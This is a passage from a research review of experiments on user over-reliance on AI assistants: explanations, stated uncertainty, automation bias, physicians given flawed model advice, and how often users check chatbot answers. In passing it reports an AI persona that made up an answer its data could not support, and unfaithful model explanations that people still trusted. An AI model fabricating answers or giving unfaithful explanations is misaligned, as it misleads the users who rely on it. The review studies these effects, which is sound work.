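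Explanations also made people less likely to have a follow-up question. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3 percent wrote a question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6 percent when the wrong answer included an explanation. When users stop asking questions, the model has fewer chances to mention a limit.

### Length and empty reasons

One explanation for these results is that readers judge a text by features that are easy to see. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often find explanations convincing even when they contain little content, or content that experts consider irrelevant. Superficial features have more influence when people have little time or knowledge. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues. When people in that study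 saw the answers separately, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and on multiple-choice questions this probability can be a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right. Chat assistants do not usually display it, so users have to judge from the text. The researchers used this probability as the model's confidence and compared it with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. They called the difference between the two the calibration gap, and the difference in how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

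In one set of experiments, 301 people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be correct. Some saw multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw short trivia answers from GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The researchers had selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly. Some participants may have overestimated the models' accuracy because they were used to better answers.

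In a second experiment, people read explanations of answers. The explanations came in three lengths and opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. A long account of how the assistant might have misread a date could likewise reassure the tenant more than a short one, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test explanations of failures.

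Both gaps narrowed when the opening words matched the model's internal confidence. This result is more encouraging for model-generated limits, because people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones and didn't just become more doubtful. But the researchers read the probabilities from outside the model and picked the matching version themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an assistant could do this on its own.

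### Arguing against its own answer

A model can also write reasons to reject its answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

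There were five groups of 25 participants. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth read arguments for and against it.

| Text with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
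|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 percent | 54.2 percent | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 percent | 51.0 percent | 15.0 points |
| Argument for | 74.0 percent | 58.0 percent | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 percent | 46.9 percent | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't support this for traces. People accepted 54 percent of wrong answers with or without a trace, but accepted many more right answers when they saw one. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and of right answers by almost 14.

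The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

By this measure, the group that saw only answers did worst, at 47.3 percent. The other groups ranged from 40.9 to 43.9 percent, with the lowest figure for people who read arguments on both sides. This format also reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, and people who read it accepted more right answers than people who read no explanation. But each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

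Arguments against an answer resemble a statement of limits because they point to a possible weakness. But the model wrote them for every answer, right or wrong, so people couldn't tell from their presence whether a given answer was wrong. The arguments could help only through their content and how convincing each side was.

Participants' ratings of whether an explanation helped them understand the model were a poor guide to whether they judged its answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for 83.0 percent of answers and the reasoning trace for 56.5 percent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. A confusing trace may have been a useful sign that the answer was wrong, but people may also have called a trace unhelpful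 because they already doubted the answer.

### Explaining uncertainty beside the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a model's account of its own limits. In the study, 208 people checked eight claims with the help of an AI system whose verdicts were right on half of them. Everyone saw the system's true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents the system had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

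One group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. A second group read reasons for the verdict. A third read reasons for the system's uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted and showed whether each had made the system more or less certain. For example, the system rated the claim "a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build" as false with 31 percent certainty, and the third group saw which passages had raised or lowered that figure.

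| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 percent | 35.5 percent | 83 percent |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1 percent | 39.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4 percent | 32.1 percent | 55 percent |

The researchers expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance, but the groups did not differ significantly in their use of the verdicts (*p* = .164). People who read about uncertainty used slightly fewer verdicts of both kinds, which looks more like a small general drop in reliance than better judgement.

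Significantly fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation of either kind, presumably because they thought the explanation was enough. Opening less of the evidence didn't measurably harm their decisions here, but it could if an explanation left out the passage that mattered.

All three groups already had a certainty figure and easy access to the evidence, so an explanation of the uncertainty could add little. Some participants also found these explanations contradictory. In the windmill case, the explanation quoted evidence against the claim, then cited part of the same sentence as a reason to be less certain that the claim was false. The percentage gave people less information but was much easier to read.

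People who trusted the system less were more likely to report using the evidence, with a modest correlation of −0.29. Stating a model's uncertainty might therefore help by leading readers to the evidence, but in this experiment people who read about uncertainty opened less of it than people who saw only a percentage.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In the fact-checking experiment, 64 percent of people opened both documents for every claim. Kim's participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. The tasks differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that checking took less effort in the first experiment, where the documents opened beside the claim, than in Kim's, where the links led to other websites.

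Critics say explanations increase over-reliance, and supporters reply that an explanation helps if it makes a wrong answer easier to catch. Blanchard and colleagues note that sources reduce the effort of checking, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. They also list an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with simulated AI advice, some of it wrong. In a maze, an explanation could make checking easier. Finding the way out may take minutes, but if the AI draws its proposed route, a user can see in seconds whether it goes through a wall.

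Checking is worth the effort when

*c* < *e* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of a check that would catch the error, *e* is the chance the user gives to the answer being wrong, and *L* is what a wrong answer would cost her. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the assistant is wrong about her notice period, and that a mistake would cost her the equivalent of 120 minutes. The most she should spend on checking is 12 minutes. Reading the whole lease would take longer than that, so she accepts the answer. If the assistant adds that the period is in clause 12, she can check in two minutes, and it becomes worth doing.

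But the same explanation may also persuade her that the answer is right. If she now puts the chance of an error at one in 100, even a two-minute check is too long, because checking saves her only 1.2 minutes on average. An explanation therefore makes checking more worthwhile only if it shortens the check by a larger proportion than it reduces her doubt. Kim's inconsistent explanations were quick to check. Anyone who compared the two population figures could reject the answer about Brazil without leaving the page, though most people did not.

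A statement of limits can help users judge the risk of an error and decide where to check. The warning "I may have misread the number in clause 12" raises a tenant's estimate of the risk and directs her to that number. "I may be wrong" might also raise her estimate, but it doesn't help her decide where to check.

### Explaining only when trust is too low or too high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether an assistant should choose its explanation to suit the user's current trust. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the assistant's advice and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

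Doctors' trust affected their next decision. They accepted 26 percent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was higher.

The researchers gave some participants an explanation supporting the advice only when their trust was below 5. At those times, these participants rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions than people who never had explanations. Participants who always saw explanations did not benefit as much, and among the doctors accuracy got worse. This is probably because people who already trusted the assistant enough also saw explanations supporting wrong advice.

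When trust was above 8, other participants read a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong without rejecting the advice. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 percent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. The result is some of the best evidence that a model can reduce over-reliance by writing reasons for doubt, provided that they appear when people need them. A final test, with two groups of 30 people, combined the two kinds of explanation and used Llama 3.1, a small language model, in place of simulated advice.

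| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4 percent | 42.4 percent |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1 percent | 44.4 percent |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4 percent | 67.8 percent |

When trust was high, the explanations may have helped partly by slowing people down, since a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance in a separate experiment. But when trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did little, so the content of the supporting explanations probably mattered.

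An ordinary chat assistant would struggle to copy this method. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every problem. They also tried to estimate trust from the assistant's record and users' answers, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with reported trust (0.51), and none of their methods identified moments of high or low trust well. Participants also learned the right answer after each problem, while the tenant may not learn it. A counter-explanation could also do harm if the assistant is much more accurate than the user.

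### Who wrote the explanation

Wang, Pynadath and Hill studied automatically generated explanations in a human-robot team in 2016, long before people used chat assistants. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared human and machine explanations of answers to reading questions, using written text and maps that highlight important words. The more recent experiments by Kim, Palod, Warren and their colleagues compared texts by their content rather than by who wrote them.

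None of these experiments shows users the same operating limit written once by an engineer and once by a model, and neither does any study listed in the table in Blanchard and colleagues' review. The closest in subject is an experiment by Kaate and colleagues with an AI-generated persona, a fictional customer for product research. The persona made up an answer to a question that its data could not answer, and the researchers examined whether people adopted it. Blanchard and colleagues include an explicit statement that no data exist among the cues that have changed behaviour, but they doubt that an organisation's assistant would give one unprompted.

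Researchers edited or checked the explanations in these experiments, whereas users of a real assistant see its explanations unedited. Kim's team made small edits to ChatGPT's explanations so that they read alike. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers corrected explanations that had left out required information. Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write most of their explanations, and one of them checked that each supporting explanation matched its advice.

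Directly comparing engineers' warnings with the assistant's would take at least two tests. In the first, all participants could read the same sentence about misread dates, but half would be told that engineers wrote it from test results and half that the assistant wrote it. Any difference in reliance would then come from what people believed about the author. In the second, engineers and the assistant would each write their own warning, and people would see a warning beside right and wrong dates without being told who wrote it. This would show whose warnings help people more, including whether a warning about the specific date is more useful even if such warnings are wrong more often.

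## Whether users keep independent judgement as use continues

The tenant may keep using the same assistant for months. By then she will have forgotten some of what she read about its limits, and a warning she does remember will help only if she still thinks for herself about its answers. To measure this, researchers can observe whether she forms a view before she sees the assistant's answer, looks at evidence the assistant didn't write, and keeps a right answer when the assistant argues against it. If she keeps a wrong answer against good advice, she is under-relying on the assistant rather than showing independent judgement.

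Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways of losing this independence. In weak automation bias, people follow an automated cue without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway. The tenant shows the weak form if she never opens the lease, and the strong form if she reads "sixty days" there and still gives thirty days' notice. A statement of limits that includes where to check could help with the weak form, but it would help less with the strong form, because she has already read the lease and decided to believe the assistant.

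Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 cockpit study in which pilots received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Other indicators contradicted the checklist, but three-quarters of the pilots shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. These figures don't show how many of the pilots had looked at the other indicators.

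### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

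The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the answer the participant had already reached. The instructions also told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, which amounts to a general disclaimer.

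The table gives the percentage of people who ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | People | Told the right answer after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
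| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

The third experiment had 420 participants, 217 of whom saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth had 386, of whom 123 played the human advisers.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that people were unsure about, so many of them might have changed their answer anyway. For someone who starts with confidence *c*, Jones and colleagues put the chance of switching without any persuasion at

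(1 − *c*) ÷ 2

Average confidence on that question was 21 percent in the first experiment, which gives a chance of about 40 percent. In the third experiment, people were right and on average 95 percent confident, so the chance was only about 3 percent. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, and without feedback, 48 percent of those whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still gave up their right answer. Among those with the helpful adviser, 38 percent did, so the adviser's record had no detectable effect (*p* = .35).

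When people were told how an assistant had done, their independence depended on its record. With this feedback, 21 percent followed the unhelpful assistant into error, while 67 percent followed the helpful one. People who had seen an assistant proved right four times were more willing to give up a correct answer on its advice than people who had not been told how it had done. A user who checks an assistant carefully for a month and finds no mistakes could become easier to mislead in the second month.

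People without feedback could sometimes recognise bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But resisting some of the unhelpful adviser's wrong answers didn't make them warier of its next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

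Even people who reached that conclusion often failed to act on it. In the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent had just followed its advice. This is a problem for any statement of limits, because such statements work by changing what users believe about the system.

Human advisers were less persuasive than the AI in the fourth experiment. Over all five conversations, people ended with the AI adviser's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers often had to defend answers they knew little about. In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 percent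 when they argued for a falsehood. For the AI, the figures were 78 and 63 percent (*p* = .06). A weak case may therefore be easier to spot when a person makes it, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

Reliance on the AI started high and mostly fell when people learned of its errors. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. People ask about things they don't know, the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Their experiments covered five short conversations in one sitting, with an adviser that was wrong on purpose, so the results can't show what happens after months with an assistant that is usually right and makes mistakes by accident.

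### Doctors who had studied AI

Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed to know more gave better first answers, but they were no harder to talk out of those answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

A trial with doctors in Pakistan tested people with far more expertise, who had also been taught about AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model since superseded.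 Half the doctors received sound recommendations on every case, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Sound advice on all cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9 percent | 73.3 percent | −14.0 points |
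| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5 percent | 76.1 percent | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the flawed cases.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but their comparison can't isolate it because doctors with sound advice had help that the others lacked. A doctor who ignored every flawed recommendation and reasoned alone might also have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right diagnosis. A group with no AI would have made it possible to distinguish the harm from flawed advice from the lack of good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of teaching helped, only that they did not make doctors immune.

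In an earlier experiment, experience helped radiologists considerably when they were given wrong suggestions, but it did not fully protect them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82 to 46 percent among the very experienced. In a 1998 study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, however, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

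Physicians may behave differently at work than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually recommended what the physicians would have done anyway, and the comparison doesn't show how they handled its mistakes.

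Physicians already trained in AI may still benefit from being told how accurate its advice is likely to be in a particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half, but the trial can't show which piece of information helped. The ratings came from three other language models rather than from engineers' tests or the model's own account of itself.

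### Who checks, and when

Researchers have begun to record how often people check a chatbot's output in conditions closer to ordinary use, where no one plants errors or scores users' answers.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did.

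Checking the chatbot's answers seemed to be a personal habit. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere, and it made no detectable difference whether the chatbot was right on a given question. More people may never check than this suggests, because the researchers excluded anyone who accepted every answer and finished in under five minutes. They judged that these people weren't making an effort, but some users probably treat chatbots that way.

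People also consulted other sources more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. A statement of limits is meant to create this kind of belief, but people who held it agreed less with the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones, as if they had read a general warning. Those who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and no worse when it was right. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that knowing how these systems work can improve judgement.

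Users in real conversations also questioned a minority of answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed exchanges from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants, recorded up to 2025. They used a language model to classify how users replied to answers that could be checked. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7 percent of 368,644 cases, and carried on in the rest.

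The wording of an answer had little to do with whether users questioned it. When an assistant expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was about 10 percent higher, after adjusting for topic, model and length. Disclaimers had similarly modest associations with asking and disputing. Assistants referred to research, experts or another authority in about 32 percent of answers but gave a web address in only 1.3 percent, so users who wanted to check often had no link to follow.

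A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than one who had not. Most of this came from differences between conversations, since some users questioned almost everything and others almost nothing. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70 percent of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing. The records miss an important kind of checking, because a user who quietly looked something up and was satisfied appears in them as someone who carried on.

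People say they check more than this. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, mostly students, and found that 67 percent agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. They most often said they always verify facts (68 percent) and numbers (52 percent). Those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they checked, which appears to contradict Yazan's result. But Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may like to think of themselves as careful. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people opened, so their result deserves more weight.

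None of these studies followed the same users for months. They suggest that people differ in how much they check, but they can't show whether someone who checks in her first week still does so in her twentieth.

### Answering first, waiting and being accountable

If checking depends on habit, a maker may achieve more by changing what users do than by telling them about limits. An assistant could ask the tenant for her own answer, or make her wait, before showing its own. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept advice.

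Buçinca and colleagues did influential work on this in 2021, before chat assistants were in general use. Biswas and Lin summarise the finding as less over-reliance but more effort. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, a ten-second pause helped when people's trust was high, which is consistent with that finding.

The effort adds up because the user has to make it even when the answer is right. Suppose the tenant asks 100 questions and the assistant gets five wrong. If a ten-second pause before each answer leads her to catch one more error, she has waited almost 17 minutes to catch it. That is worthwhile if the error would have cost her a month's rent, but not if it was a wrong date in a quiz. A designer could limit the pause to answers with serious consequences, if the system could recognise them.

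Answering first gives a user something to defend, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues show that this is often not enough. Much of the harm came from argument. In the third experiment, a one-line hint with no reasons persuaded 17 percent of people in the final round, while a conversation persuaded 42 percent. A first answer may therefore protect users better against a bare verdict than against an assistant that can reply to every objection. Because every participant committed to an answer first, the experiments don't show how much worse people would have done without one. A user also can't answer first if she has no idea of the answer.

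In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the same study found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following a computer's wrong instructions. Skitka and colleagues argued that attention and effort matter more than such beliefs when the evidence takes work to find. That would explain why accountability can help people who already know that an aid is fallible, since it gives them a reason to make the effort.

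Accountability is harder to apply to chatbot users. The tenant will face the consequences if her notice period is wrong, but perhaps not for months, and nobody will ask her to justify how she reached her answer. An employer could ask staff to name the source they checked before they use an assistant's figures. Even then, the prospect of blame doesn't always make people check. The lawyers who filed a brief with invented citations hadn't checked them, even though they were answerable to a court, which sanctioned them.

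### From the cockpit to the chatbot

Much of the evidence on stated limits comes from cockpits, control rooms and simulations of them. Chatbot users work under different conditions, which change how much a stated limit can help them.

| Condition | Cockpit or control room | Chatbot | Usefulness of a stated limit to a chatbot user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Operators practise the task | Most users have none | More of it is news to her, but she can do less about it | Inference |
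| Independent evidence | Instruments in view | She has to find a source, which may be wrong | Less, unless she has the source to hand | Partly tested |
| Range of failures | Narrow | Wide | Less, because each statement covers fewer errors | Partly tested |
| Outcomes | Often visible within minutes | Late or never visible | More, because she has few other ways to learn the limit | Inference |
| Software | Changes go through formal revision | Changes often, sometimes unannounced | Less, because the statement may be out of date | Inference |

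A trained pilot who reads that an aid may misjudge ice on the tail already knows what tail icing feels like and how to recover from it. A statement of limits may teach a chatbot user something no course has taught her, but she may not be able to correct the error herself. Such a statement could therefore help untrained users more or less than trained ones, and no experiment has compared the two groups using the same assistant with the same statement.

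Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right. Pyae argues that chatbot users are better placed than users of many older decision aids, because they can compare an answer with other sources in seconds. In Yazan's study, however, people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could lead people to the same mistake. They also cite experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to believe false or misleading news articles.

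Stringham's mathematics problems provide some direct evidence that a general AI assistant fails in a wider range of ways than cruise control does, since most of GPT-4o's errors on them fell outside any group worth warning about. Extending this pattern to other subjects is an inference. A company could narrow the range of failures by building an assistant for a single job, such as reading leases, and a list of that assistant's limits might be almost as useful as one for cruise control.

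The lack of feedback on outcomes is the only condition that favours stating limits to chatbot users. The tenant, unlike an operator, may never see the result of an error, so a statement could tell her something that experience won't. But the general caution that Jones and colleagues gave their participants did not make up for the missing feedback. A specific statement might do better, but nobody has yet tested one in the same design. It would also have to keep working without the occasional visible failure that reminds an operator why the warning is there.

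A correct statement of an AI system's limits can become wrong when the software changes. Yazan and colleagues first planned to take their questions from a public collection that language models had answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them. A user who had memorised those failures would have rejected correct answers. An update could also introduce a fault in something she had learned to trust, leading her to accept wrong answers. The studies of drivers and trainee operators kept the system the same throughout, so they don't show how people unlearn a limit that no longer applies.

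Having time to check an automated system's output evidently doesn't ensure that people will. Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency to competition between tasks, so a chatbot user who is only reading an answer might be expected to check it more carefully. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans.
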